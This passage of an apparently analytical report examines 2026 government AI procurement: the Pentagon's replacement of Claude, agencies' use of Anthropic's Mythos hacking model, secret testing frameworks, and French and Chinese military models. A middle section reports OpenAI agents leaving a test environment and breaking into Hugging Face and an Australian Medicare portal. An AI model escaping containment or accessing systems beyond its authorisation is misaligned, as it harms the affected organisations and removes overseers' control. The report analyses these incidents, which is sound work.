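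The Pentagon may have wanted more control over its models, which would fit the timing. A buyer that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it after a quarrel with the developer and can retrain it to refuse fewer requests. The Pentagon praised developers that "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities" for its missions, which sounds like a comment on Anthropic. Open weights would have solved only part of that dispute, because Anthropic already could not withdraw or alter a model that the Pentagon had installed. They would mainly have allowed the Pentagon to change the model and keep improving it without Anthropic.

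Local operation is another possible reason. OpenAI's agreement keeps its models off computers in the field, but a small enough open-weight model could run on a ship or vehicle with no connection to a data centre. NVIDIA's chips are already used in the field. The Intercept cites a New York Times report about fully autonomous drones whose software ran on them. Michael did not mention this use, and software that steers a drone need not be a language model.

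Cost is a less convincing explanation. Open weights can save a buyer licence fees, but the buyer still has to pay for computers and engineers to run the model. The government had also been paying very little for closed models, as in the one-dollar deals for civilian agencies.

There is no sign that caution was the reason, although open weights could support a cautious approach. Government engineers could examine the model directly, let outside experts test it, and keep a version that had proved reliable indefinitely. But an open-weight model can have as much RL training as a closed one, as DeepSeek R1 does. A buyer who can retrain the model can also make it less restrained as easily as more restrained.

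ARY News reported that Reflection's backers include 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. This political connection does not show that anyone favored the company. NVIDIA also has a stake in Reflection, which makes the two open-weight suppliers somewhat less independent of each other than a policy of diverse supply would suggest.

The agreements do not show that either company's models took over any of Claude's work. When Michael described how Maven users liked the replacements, he named ChatGPT and Grok. The Pentagon may have wanted the open-weight models as a reserve or for other jobs.

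### How far the move got

To replace Claude, Pentagon staff had to remove it from each connected system separately, and the replacement had to pass security reviews. One expert told Scientific American that changing software at the Pentagon can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. On March 17, CDAO head Cameron Stanley said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products then used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

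In June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by September 1, before the Pentagon's deadline, the Taiwanese site TechNews reported in *封殺速度加快* (2026).

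On September 10, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved. According to Vincent, he said the work in Maven and other Palantir systems had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of September. Even on that schedule, the move would finish about a month after the six-month period that Hegseth had set in February. Michael did not explain what the 90 percent measured. It could be the number of systems or users, or the amount of work, and the share left to move could be quite different for each.

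The Pentagon had good reason to finish replacing Claude, especially after the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion on September 25. But Michael's forecast does not show that the last tenth moved on time. Organisations often leave their most difficult systems until last, and Michael did not name the ones still using Claude. If Maven did move months earlier, the Pentagon had already replaced Claude in the system where its mistakes could do the most harm.

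### Did users prefer the replacements?

Michael said the change had "been great". He said Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT "liked it a lot better than Anthropic", and they found Grok "way faster than both of them". He added that different models suited different missions.

Independent reports from earlier in the year suggest the opposite. In May, Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors told Reuters that they were reluctant to give up Anthropic's tools, which they considered superior to the alternatives. Another Reuters report, carried by WDEZ, found that people in the federal government widely saw Anthropic's models as more capable than rival products. One official's account to Vincent of working faster with Claude at home is weaker evidence, because GenAI.mil's limited tools could explain the difference even if its models were just as good.

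Both accounts could be accurate, because the models changed between May and September. Staff who preferred Claude in the spring may have been comparing it with older versions of ChatGPT or Grok. The Maven users may have compared a new ChatGPT with an old Claude, since the Pentagon had little reason to install upgrades from a company it was removing. Their preference would then reflect the age of the two models more than the developers.

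Michael is also a poor witness on this question. He negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the case for excluding it and was responsible for the replacement, so he would have found it awkward to admit that troops had received something worse. He gave reporters no test scores or error rates. The Pentagon could probably produce some by running ChatGPT and Grok through the tasks its testers had used to evaluate Claude, and so find out which model left out or misread more of the intelligence. Grok's speed does not show how accurate it is, and a faster model that makes more mistakes could be a bad choice for targeting.

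Apart from the dispute with Anthropic, Michael worried about relying on one developer that might fall behind, because he thought the lead in AI could change "every month". Having several models would also allow a safeguard that Michael did not mention, in which one model reads the same intelligence as another and alerts an officer when they disagree. Models trained in similar ways might share some mistakes, but the check would catch others, and the Pentagon could try it with products it already has.

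## Mythos and the agent incidents of 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk five weeks earlier, yet a Pentagon agency was reportedly using Mythos within two weeks of the announcement. Later that year, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems, including one run by the Australian government.

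Both episodes gave government buyers a reason to consider weaker or more restricted models. US officials mostly responded by trying to control who else could get the strongest models and asking to test them before release. News reports on the incidents do not name any agency that switched to a less capable agent for its own work.

### Which agencies sought Mythos

Mythos Preview can find flaws in software and write exploits, programs that use a flaw to make a computer do something its owner did not intend. AI Law Wiki's *White House Opposes Anthropic Mythos* (2026) reports that in testing the model found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*,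 also found the model significantly better than earlier models at multi-step attacks.

Anthropic gave Mythos to more than 40 companies and other organisations so they could secure their systems, a programme it called Project Glasswing. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the company briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside Anthropic could use the model, and later extended access to government partners. It did not charge national-security customers for its work on securing critical software.

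By mid-April, the White House was negotiating with Anthropic over using Mythos across the government. Every agency except the Pentagon wanted it, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Three days later, two sources said the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was already using it (Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify this (Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). The NSA protects sensitive government networks and also breaks into foreign ones. AI Law Wiki reports that the agency used Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products and other common software, which could serve either purpose.

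| Agency | What it was reportedly doing with Mythos in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| NSA | Using it to find flaws in widely used software |
| NASA | Beginning to deploy it |
| Commerce Department's AI testing centre | Testing it |
| Office of Management and Budget | Writing protocols so that agencies could use it |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Briefed, but without access |

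CISA's lack of access to Mythos is surprising because its job is to help civilian agencies and companies defend their networks. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had spent a year reducing the agency's capacity, but could not establish whether this turmoil had slowed the agency down. CISA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, had also told staff to block Anthropic's tools after the president's order in February. There is no sign that CISA looked at Mythos and decided it was too dangerous.

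NASA ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's services when the president ordered agencies to drop them. It began deploying Mythos less than two months later, after Judge Rita Lin suspended the order. The deployment is better evidence of what NASA's staff wanted than the earlier cutoff, because nobody had ordered it.

Agencies' demand for Mythos is strong evidence that they wanted capability, but weaker evidence about how they weigh the risks of agents. The main fear about Mythos was that criminals or hostile states would use it for cyberattacks. An agency with that fear has good reason to want the model first, so it can fix its own software before attackers have something similar. It might still worry about an agent that exceeds its instructions.

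### What the California judge inferred

Lin used the talks about Mythos as evidence against the Pentagon's case for excluding Anthropic. The government had argued that Anthropic might secretly poison a model to harm national security. Lin found that officials had meanwhile discussed using the company's newest model in a range of sensitive settings, and that the government offered no evidence to explain why. She called this "inconsistent with any genuine belief that Anthropic is an adversary".

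Her inference is reasonable, but a government could distrust a supplier and still use its model for some jobs. An engineer can check whether a flaw reported by Mythos is real, while a commander has much less time to check an intelligence summary during a battle. Finding flaws in Microsoft's software is therefore one of the safer uses for a model from a suspected saboteur, although a poisoned model could leave out the flaws its maker wanted to keep unpatched.

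The government could have made this argument but did not. Part of the evidence was also second-hand, because Lin relied on news reports about what the NSA and NASA were doing. The government's enthusiasm for Mythos remains hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, even though the D.C. Circuit later ruled for the Pentagon.

### How large the gain was

Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos's abilities. In June, Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and treated the ability to find flaws separately from the ability to exploit them.

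For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The two models had looked equal in some earlier comparisons, partly because testers had used an early version of Mythos and partly because the tests were too easy to separate them.

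The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was about 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, so some of the increase may reflect more searching. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can also recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program that other AI tools had reportedly already examined, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

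Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was about as good at finding flaws as an elite security researcher, but that earlier models were already very good. Mythos's practical advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws mattered, which save reviewers a lot of time.

These results suggest that an agency that only wanted to scan its own code could probably have found many of the same flaws with GPT-5.5 or a cheaper model, if it had enough staff to sort through the reports. An agency that needed working exploits, as the NSA does for spying, would have lost more by choosing a weaker model. But on the earlier trend, an equally capable model would have arrived by about November 2026, so a cautious buyer could have waited. Its software would have been exposed in the meantime if an attacker got a comparable model sooner.

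### Access after April

Anthropic soon wanted to give Mythos to about 70 more companies, for a total of roughly 120 organisations, but the White House objected. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials worried about misuse and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many customers without making the model worse for the government. Anthropic replied that computing power "is not a constraint", Axios reported in *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

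At the end of April, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the supply-chain designation and adopt Mythos, according to Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026). In June, agencies were still waiting, and several senior technology officials were frustrated that nobody had told them how to get or use the model, according to Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026). *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) describes some officials who wanted direction on letting Mythos scan their networks and others who asked why they had no access.

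These officials asked for direction before letting a hacking model scan a government network because they were cautious about what it was allowed to access, but they still wanted the strongest model.

#### The suspension in June

Anthropic released Mythos 5, a modest improvement, on June 9. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered it to block all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model for general use. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that the company complied by disabling both models for all its customers. Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a way around the models' safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that the order followed concerns Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised with the White House.

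The restrictions also affected the government's own users. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, although earlier versions might have stayed available under existing arrangements. Any NSA analyst who went back to the older Mythos Preview did so because of an export order, not because the NSA thought the older model was safer.

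The June order is the clearest case in which the US government withdrew a frontier model because of a danger in the model itself. The government acted as a regulator, under export law, because it was concerned about foreign access. Within three weeks, by July 1, the Commerce Department had agreed to lift the controls, and Kelley and DiMolfetta expected both models to return to their users (*US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026).

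The government was still divided over Anthropic in September. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the company and President Trump were "in tune", while the Pentagon's Emil Michael said the designation stood (FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026). Lin's rulings freed civilian agencies to use Anthropic's models, but the NSA's position is unclear because the Pentagon's deadline for removing them has passed.

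### What OpenAI's agents did

On July 21, OpenAI reported that an agent it was testing had left its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Sparke Helmore, *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*). OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" (Scimex, *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself*).

An earlier incident became public two months later. In June, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task had got into a website where Australia publishes statistics about Medicare, its public health insurance scheme (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). The Australian government said the agent reached both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of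 them from May or June.

Anthropic has had similar incidents. A CBS News video described one as the fourth of its kind. A government could not avoid such incidents just by switching between these two suppliers.

These cases are close to what advocates of cautious AI had warned about. A person gave an agent an ordinary goal, such as health research, and the agent pursued it in a way nobody had authorised. The agents' capability was also part of the danger, since a weaker agent might have tried the same thing and failed.

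### Tests before release

Mythos had made the White House more interested in testing before any of the agent incidents became public. In early May, its cyber office was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI models deployed to federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). These tests would have come close to a safety standard for government buyers, depending on what the Pentagon tested and whether a model could fail. Some officials preferred a system in which the government got new models first but could not block their release, Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

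On May 5, the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let government evaluators examine the companies' frontier models before public release, including in classified settings, according to AI Law Wiki's *CAISI Agreements Expand to Google, Microsoft, xAI* (2026). The evaluators look at national-security risks and capabilities. A test of whether a model could help someone attack a power grid is useful to the whole country, but a hospital administrator could not use it to estimate how often the model will exceed its instructions.

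#### The unpublished framework

In June, Trump ordered officials to create a review process for frontier models. Officials discussed a draft with developers at the White House on August 4. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present, and links the meeting to the incidents in which models had apparently gone rogue. The companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), and officials finalised it that month.

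Taking part is voluntary, and the government has asked developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, Semafor reported. Under the June order, the director of the NSA decides which models the process covers, and the tests behind that decision may be classified. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework's details and that only a select group of companies would know them. The details were still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

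The framework need not slow government purchases. Hegseth's 30-day limit starts at public release, and the review takes place before then, so the Pentagon could have a reviewed model without waiting longer. The review could even speed up purchases if security officials accepted its results in place of some of their own checks.

The strongest objection is that outsiders, and agencies whose officials have not seen the criteria, cannot tell what passing the review means. Semafor's columnist thought the secrecy was hiding a different weakness, that the government did not yet have good tests. He compared the situation to aviation in the 1920s.

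A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that officials mostly left open-source developers out of the preview. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that leading developers will have little choice but to join if agencies come to expect participation from companies that want federal contracts. Large companies already have the security teams and government contacts to take part, but a small developer of deliberately cautious AI would lack them and might have to pass a secret process designed around a very different product.

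The companies pitched ideas to keep federal contracts coming while members of Congress attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). They may have feared that the incidents would make agencies stop buying, but a company would protect its federal revenue even if that risk were small.

#### Who controls the testers

The testing centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. An administration that wants agencies to adopt AI quickly could pressure testers who find a reason to wait, although PBS News did not report that this had happened.

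In September the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British government testers until it had taken steps to secure US systems, according to a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request makes sense if a new model can find flaws in American networks. But the British institute had tested Mythos Preview and published its findings, and delaying its access to new models removes an independent check that other buyers could have used.

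### Australia's response

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the Medicare breach in a speech to the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed with how slowly the company had disclosed it. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report an incident from June (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that later showed delays and worries in Canberra as well.

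Albanese was complaining as the leader of a government whose portal an agent had entered. None of these reports describes the agent as one that the government had bought or set to work there. The agent would still have got in if Australia had bought the most cautious AI available, or none at all. A government in that position has more to gain from rules for developers, faster disclosure and better-defended websites than from changing what it buys. By November, Information Age was reporting that Australia planned a crackdown on AI.

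Existing law may cover some of this. The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore has examined how Australia's criminal and privacy laws might apply when an AI system accesses data without permission, and what organisations should do afterwards.

Webb, a commentator whom SBS interviewed in *'Literally terrifying': Does this 'rogue' experiment offer a glimpse of our future?* after the Hugging Face incident, came closest to calling for weaker technology. Webb suggested that Australia could become more resilient by training more AI workers and investing in "non-frontier" AI that does not rely on OpenAI or Google. Webb worried about depending on foreign companies but thought that building a national system would be extremely expensive. Albanese's National AI Plan, announced shortly before, included faster approval for data centres to attract international investment.

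### Restricting an agent or buying a weaker one

After incidents like these, a worried agency could restrict what its agent can do by disconnecting it from the internet, letting it read files but not change them, or requiring a person to approve each action. It could instead replace the agent with a less capable one, but the replacement would do somewhat worse on every task, including harmless ones, while a restriction affects only the tasks it blocks.

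Mythos shows why most agencies would probably start with restrictions. An agency looking for flaws in its payroll software can have Mythos search a copy of the code on an isolated machine. If Mythos does something unexpected there, it can damage the copy but not the payroll. A weaker model running on the live system might miss more flaws and could still do harm. But the restriction works only if the isolation holds, and the July incident began when an agent left an environment that OpenAI had built to contain it. An agency that doubted it could contain a strong agent would have a sensible reason to buy a weaker one.

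In June, however, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could speed up both cyberattacks and defence. SBS quotes a joint official statement that attackers were already using AI to move faster and "defenders must do the same". By this reasoning, a weaker model is itself a risk because the attacker may have a stronger one. The argument is sound for network defence but does not apply to tasks without an opponent, such as paying benefits or summarising medical records.

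Trump's June memorandum on national-security AI also limits how AI can be used rather than how capable it can be. According to Klare, it bans "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against Americans and lets the government end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies. In principle, an agency might use that power against a company whose agents kept breaking into other people's systems, but the wording seems better suited to a dispute like the one with Anthropic.

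Coverage of the incidents does not mention any US or Australian agency that paused its own AI agents, removed their permissions or moved to a weaker model in response to OpenAI's disclosure. Agencies may have done so quietly, since tightening an agent's permissions is routine security work that officials rarely announce. The Pentagon opened ChatGPT to its whole workforce less than six weeks after OpenAI reported the break-in at Hugging Face.

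## France and China: armed forces that buy domestic models

France and China give their armed forces domestic models that usually trail the best American ones. France could have bought American models, so its agreement with the Paris company Mistral AI is good evidence of what it values more than capability. China's forces had much less choice, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their models in China. Officials and military researchers in the two countries mostly cite national control, secrecy and cost as reasons to use domestic models. Neither government is known to have chosen a weaker model because of concerns about AI agents, and both want agents built on the models they have.

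### The French agreement with Mistral

France's Ministry of the Armed Forces notified Mistral of a three-year framework agreement on December 16, 2025, and announced it on January 8, 2026, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. A framework agreement sets the terms for any later orders. The ministry did not disclose the agreement's value.

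The agreement is open to all the armed forces, the ministry's departments and several public bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, the national aerospace laboratory and the navy's hydrographic service, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). The Atomic Energy Commission, which designs France's nuclear warheads, can therefore use a general-purpose model, as Los Alamos can, although reports on the agreement do not mention weapons research.

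AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, oversees the arrangement. Marchandon reported for Reuters that Mistral said the models would run "on France's own infrastructure" and that it would fine-tune them (train them further for the customer). The ministry also has a supercomputer for classified AI work at Mont-Valérien, just outside Paris. Before the agreement, AMIAD's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, said in an interview published by the Ministère des Armées (*Bertrand Rondepierre*) that this machine would handle data up to the "secret" level. Neither the ministry nor Mistral has said that Mistral's models run on it, though it would be an obvious place for them.

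Army Recognition inferred from Mistral's product range that the army could use the models to translate manuals, summarise orders and search maintenance records. *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (Thierry, 2026), an interview with AMIAD's deputy technical director, provides better evidence. By October 2026, the partnership with Mistral covered drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running Pendragon, a unit of military robots.

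### How far Mistral was behind

Public accounts of the agreement do not name a model version, so outsiders cannot calculate how many months the French forces' models lag behind the frontier. They can only compare Mistral's commercial models with American ones.

In June 2025, six months before the award, Mistral released Magistral Medium, its first large reasoning model. Mistral reported a score of 73.6 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. OpenAI had reported about 74 percent for o1 in September 2024, so Mistral was about nine months behind on this one test. The gap may have changed by December, and a mathematics score is a poor guide to how well a model reads intelligence reports. Mistral released a new flagship, Mistral Large 3, two weeks before the award, but at first without a reasoning version. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released new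 flagships within a month of the award.

A year later, Mistral trailed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which sold the strongest models, and Chinese developers, which made the best open-weight ones. RTÉ's *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres* (2026) describes it as Europe's best hope of challenging the top American companies, which implies that it had not caught up with them.

By buying from Mistral, France accepted less capability but got the same kind of AI. Mistral trained Magistral with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the same general method its American competitors used. A buyer worried about reinforcement learning would have gained little by choosing Mistral.

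### Why France accepted the gap

The ministry gave its reasons in March 2025, when AMIAD and Mistral signed an earlier memorandum. *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (Ministère des Armées, 2025) says the partnership was meant to secure "leadership" and "technological sovereignty" for French defence. The ministry called Mistral one of the world's leaders in generative AI and said it was crucial for France to stay at the forefront of innovation. Officials therefore did not present the choice as a sacrifice, perhaps because they believed Mistral would catch up or because they did not want to insult a new partner.

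#### National control

To Rondepierre, sovereignty meant that the ministry should master existing technologies so that it could do the work itself "if one day we were to lose access to some of them". He did not think France could produce everything itself, and he thought the United States was probably in the lead.

The US export order to Anthropic in June 2026 made this risk more concrete. Any French headquarters that depended on Mythos 5 or Fable 5 would have lost access to them for almost three weeks.

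A domestic supplier can also fall out with its government, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. This seems to be less of a risk for France for now. In May 2026, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, defended military uses of AI, telling reporters that Europe needed its own tools because its adversaries already had them, RTÉ reported. France also has more legal power over a company in Paris than over one in San Francisco.

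The French armed forces still depend on foreign chips, cloud services and data software even when they use a French model. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Palantir, cloud et IA militaire, les nouvelles dépendances de la défense française* (2026) argues that dependence on American technology has become a central issue for the armed forces' freedom of action.

#### Secrecy

The need for secrecy better explains why the ministry wants to run models on French computers than why it wants the models to be French. Army Recognition notes that American cloud and data laws can apply to data that American companies hold abroad. But the ministry could avoid this by running a downloaded American or Chinese open-weight model on an isolated machine.

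Such a copy would have other disadvantages, which have more to do with national control and expertise than with secrecy. The ministry would have no contract for help or improvements, and would have to trust that the developer had not planted a hidden trigger. French engineers would also learn less from adapting a finished foreign product than from working with the people who built it.

#### Retraining and cost

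The ability to retrain Mistral's models probably appealed to France. Anthropic does not release its models' parameters, whereas Mistral offered to run its models on French machines and adapt them to defence work. The March 2025 memorandum also covered joint research on robotics, automation and "embedded" models, which run inside equipment such as a vehicle. A government would find it hard to get this from a supplier that sells only access to a finished model.

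Without knowing the price, outsiders cannot judge whether cost was a reason for France to choose Mistral. France was already spending a lot on national AI, including €130 million for defence AI in 2024, according to Army Recognition. American companies were offering their models to US civilian agencies for a dollar or less at the time, so France probably did not choose Mistral mainly to save money. However, a ministry that must pay for its own computers and engineers would also have found an American model expensive to run securely.

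#### The same choice for civilian offices

French civil servants have also been given a French model. In November 2025, the economy ministry and the government's digital directorate arranged a trial of Mistral Medium, a proprietary model, across several ministries, according to the economy ministry's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025). Imperatrice reported in *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (2026) that in June 2026 the government barred officials from using tools such as ChatGPT and extended its own to all staff, to protect sensitive data. The announcement came four days after the American order to Anthropic, though the trial had begun months earlier.

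France wanted control over data and suppliers both when it chose Mistral for its armed forces and when it required clerks who write letters about taxes to use a French model. The danger of military mistakes would have been a weaker reason for the second decision.

### Agents and newer models in France

French forces accept a weaker model, though it may be no less agentic. Army Recognition reports that Mistral's products for the ministry include custom agents. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) again lists robotics and automation among the research topics. In March 2025, the ministry gave AMIAD a programme to develop autonomous robots that work in packs, which was probably the origin of Pendragon.

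It is unclear how much Mistral's models decide for those robots. They might turn an officer's spoken order into a route, or coordinate the robots without human approval. Either job is closer to physical action than the work of the assistants on GenAI.mil, which could not send an email. The ministry is aware of the legal problem, because Thierry's interview covers how AMIAD reconciles the use of AI in operations with humanitarian law.

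France is also building Arcadia, AI command software intended as an answer to Palantir's Maven. France presented it to the press in September 2026 but does not expect to put it into service before the end of 2027, according to Lausson's *Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines* ("I think we must refuse to depend on American solutions") (2026). Mistral is developing Arcadia with the defence companies Thales and Safran, among others. The project failed to win European Union funding because it seemed too French, according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026).

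Arcadia shows that France accepts delays as well as weaker models to keep national control. American officers were using Claude in Maven before France had presented Arcadia as its alternative. If France had only wanted the most capable command software soon, it would have bought Maven.

France wants to bring in new AI more easily. In November 2026, its arms procurement agency was revising its contract clauses to require open systems that can take in AI from start-ups and from AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026). Such systems have standard connections, so the ministry can replace a model without rebuilding everything around it. This aim resembles Hegseth's wish for the latest models, but La Lettre reports no deadline like his 30 days.

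### What Chinese military buyers request

The main public evidence about China is procurement notices from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which describe what its units want to buy. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick of CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, analysed thousands of AI-related documents that the PLA published over three years. They found requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and other Chinese developers. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes further notices from an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives.

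| Date of notice | Models named | What the unit wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Models on a military office network, adapted for local use |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | Research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison |
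| January 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Software and AI agents on a network without internet |
| July 2, 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and help with clinical decisions |

IANS also reports a July 10 notice for a cyber range with the same "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" functions as the March 2025 one, so both may belong to the same project. McFaul and Bresnick found other units that wanted DeepSeek for propaganda, "psychological attack" and commanding a group of uncrewed vehicles.

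The May 2026 request for comments is the clearest evidence that Chinese forces want agents. In a request for comments, a buyer asks suppliers what they think of a plan at an early stage. The unit wanted to build agents using models cut off from the internet. Secrecy is enough to explain the isolation, as it was in the first US deployments.

It is harder to tell from the notices whether buyers want the newest version, because most name a family of models, such as Qwen, and Alibaba has released many versions under that name. A unit that names four competing families probably wants to be able to switch between them, which would help it keep up as they improve. CSET's summary of *China's Military AI Wish List* also describes rapid prototyping and short acquisition timelines across the PLA's AI purchases.

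#### A small domestic model that may be partly American

In May 2025, a PLA laboratory requested "DeepSeek-70B" and sixteen Nvidia H100 chips. The model was probably a version of Llama, an American model made by Meta, that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its own reasoning model, R1.

In this method, called distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to reproduce a strong model's answers. DeepSeek did not put its distilled models through a separate RL stage, so the laboratory was arguably requesting a model with less RL training. But the small model learned to imitate a teacher model that had gone through a lot of RL, and may have picked up some of its behavior.

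The laboratory may have chosen a 70-billion-parameter model over the full R1 because it wanted a model small enough to retrain, or because it wanted faster answers. Limited hardware does not seem to explain the choice, since sixteen H100s have about 1,280 gigabytes of memory and the full R1 needs roughly 700. Retraining every parameter of a 70-billion-parameter model by a standard method takes about 1,100 gigabytes, which also fits in that memory.

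### How many notices there are, and what they leave out

Nobody has published a complete count of PLA procurement notices that name a language model. In October 2025, Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported "dozens" of notices over six months for tools based on DeepSeek. A Reuters report in BusinessWorld that week put the number of military tenders at a dozen and said Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen.

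Jamestown notes that the PLA's platform publishes about 25,000 notices a day, which would be about 4.5 million in six months. If "dozens" means fifty, about one notice in 90,000 mentioned DeepSeek. That ratio is a poor measure of the PLA's interest in DeepSeek, because most notices presumably concern things like food, fuel and building work, and a single software contract can serve thousands of people.

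Two of the larger datasets end just before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so they offer almost no evidence about the demand that followed. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) studied thousands of requests from January 2023 to December 2024. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards to 1,560 organisations over the same two years.

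A notice also shows what a unit wanted, not whether it received or used the product. The House committees identified no live operation in which the military used DeepSeek. The PLA presumably leaves its most secret purchases out of public notices, so these notices may overrepresent office work and research. McFaul and Bresnick accept that their data does not support comprehensive claims about how far the PLA has adopted AI.

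The American researchers McFaul and Bresnick argue for tighter limits on China's access to chips, and the House committees' chairmen want to restrict Chinese models in the United States. Both groups therefore have reason to emphasize notices about attacks and propaganda over those about translation. The notices they quote are still useful evidence, but their selection may make China's military use of AI look more aggressive than it is.

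### Why Chinese forces buy domestic models

Export restrictions and the American developers' own rules prevent the PLA from lawfully buying Claude or ChatGPT. Its choice of DeepSeek is therefore much weaker evidence of its preferences than France's choice of Mistral is of France's.

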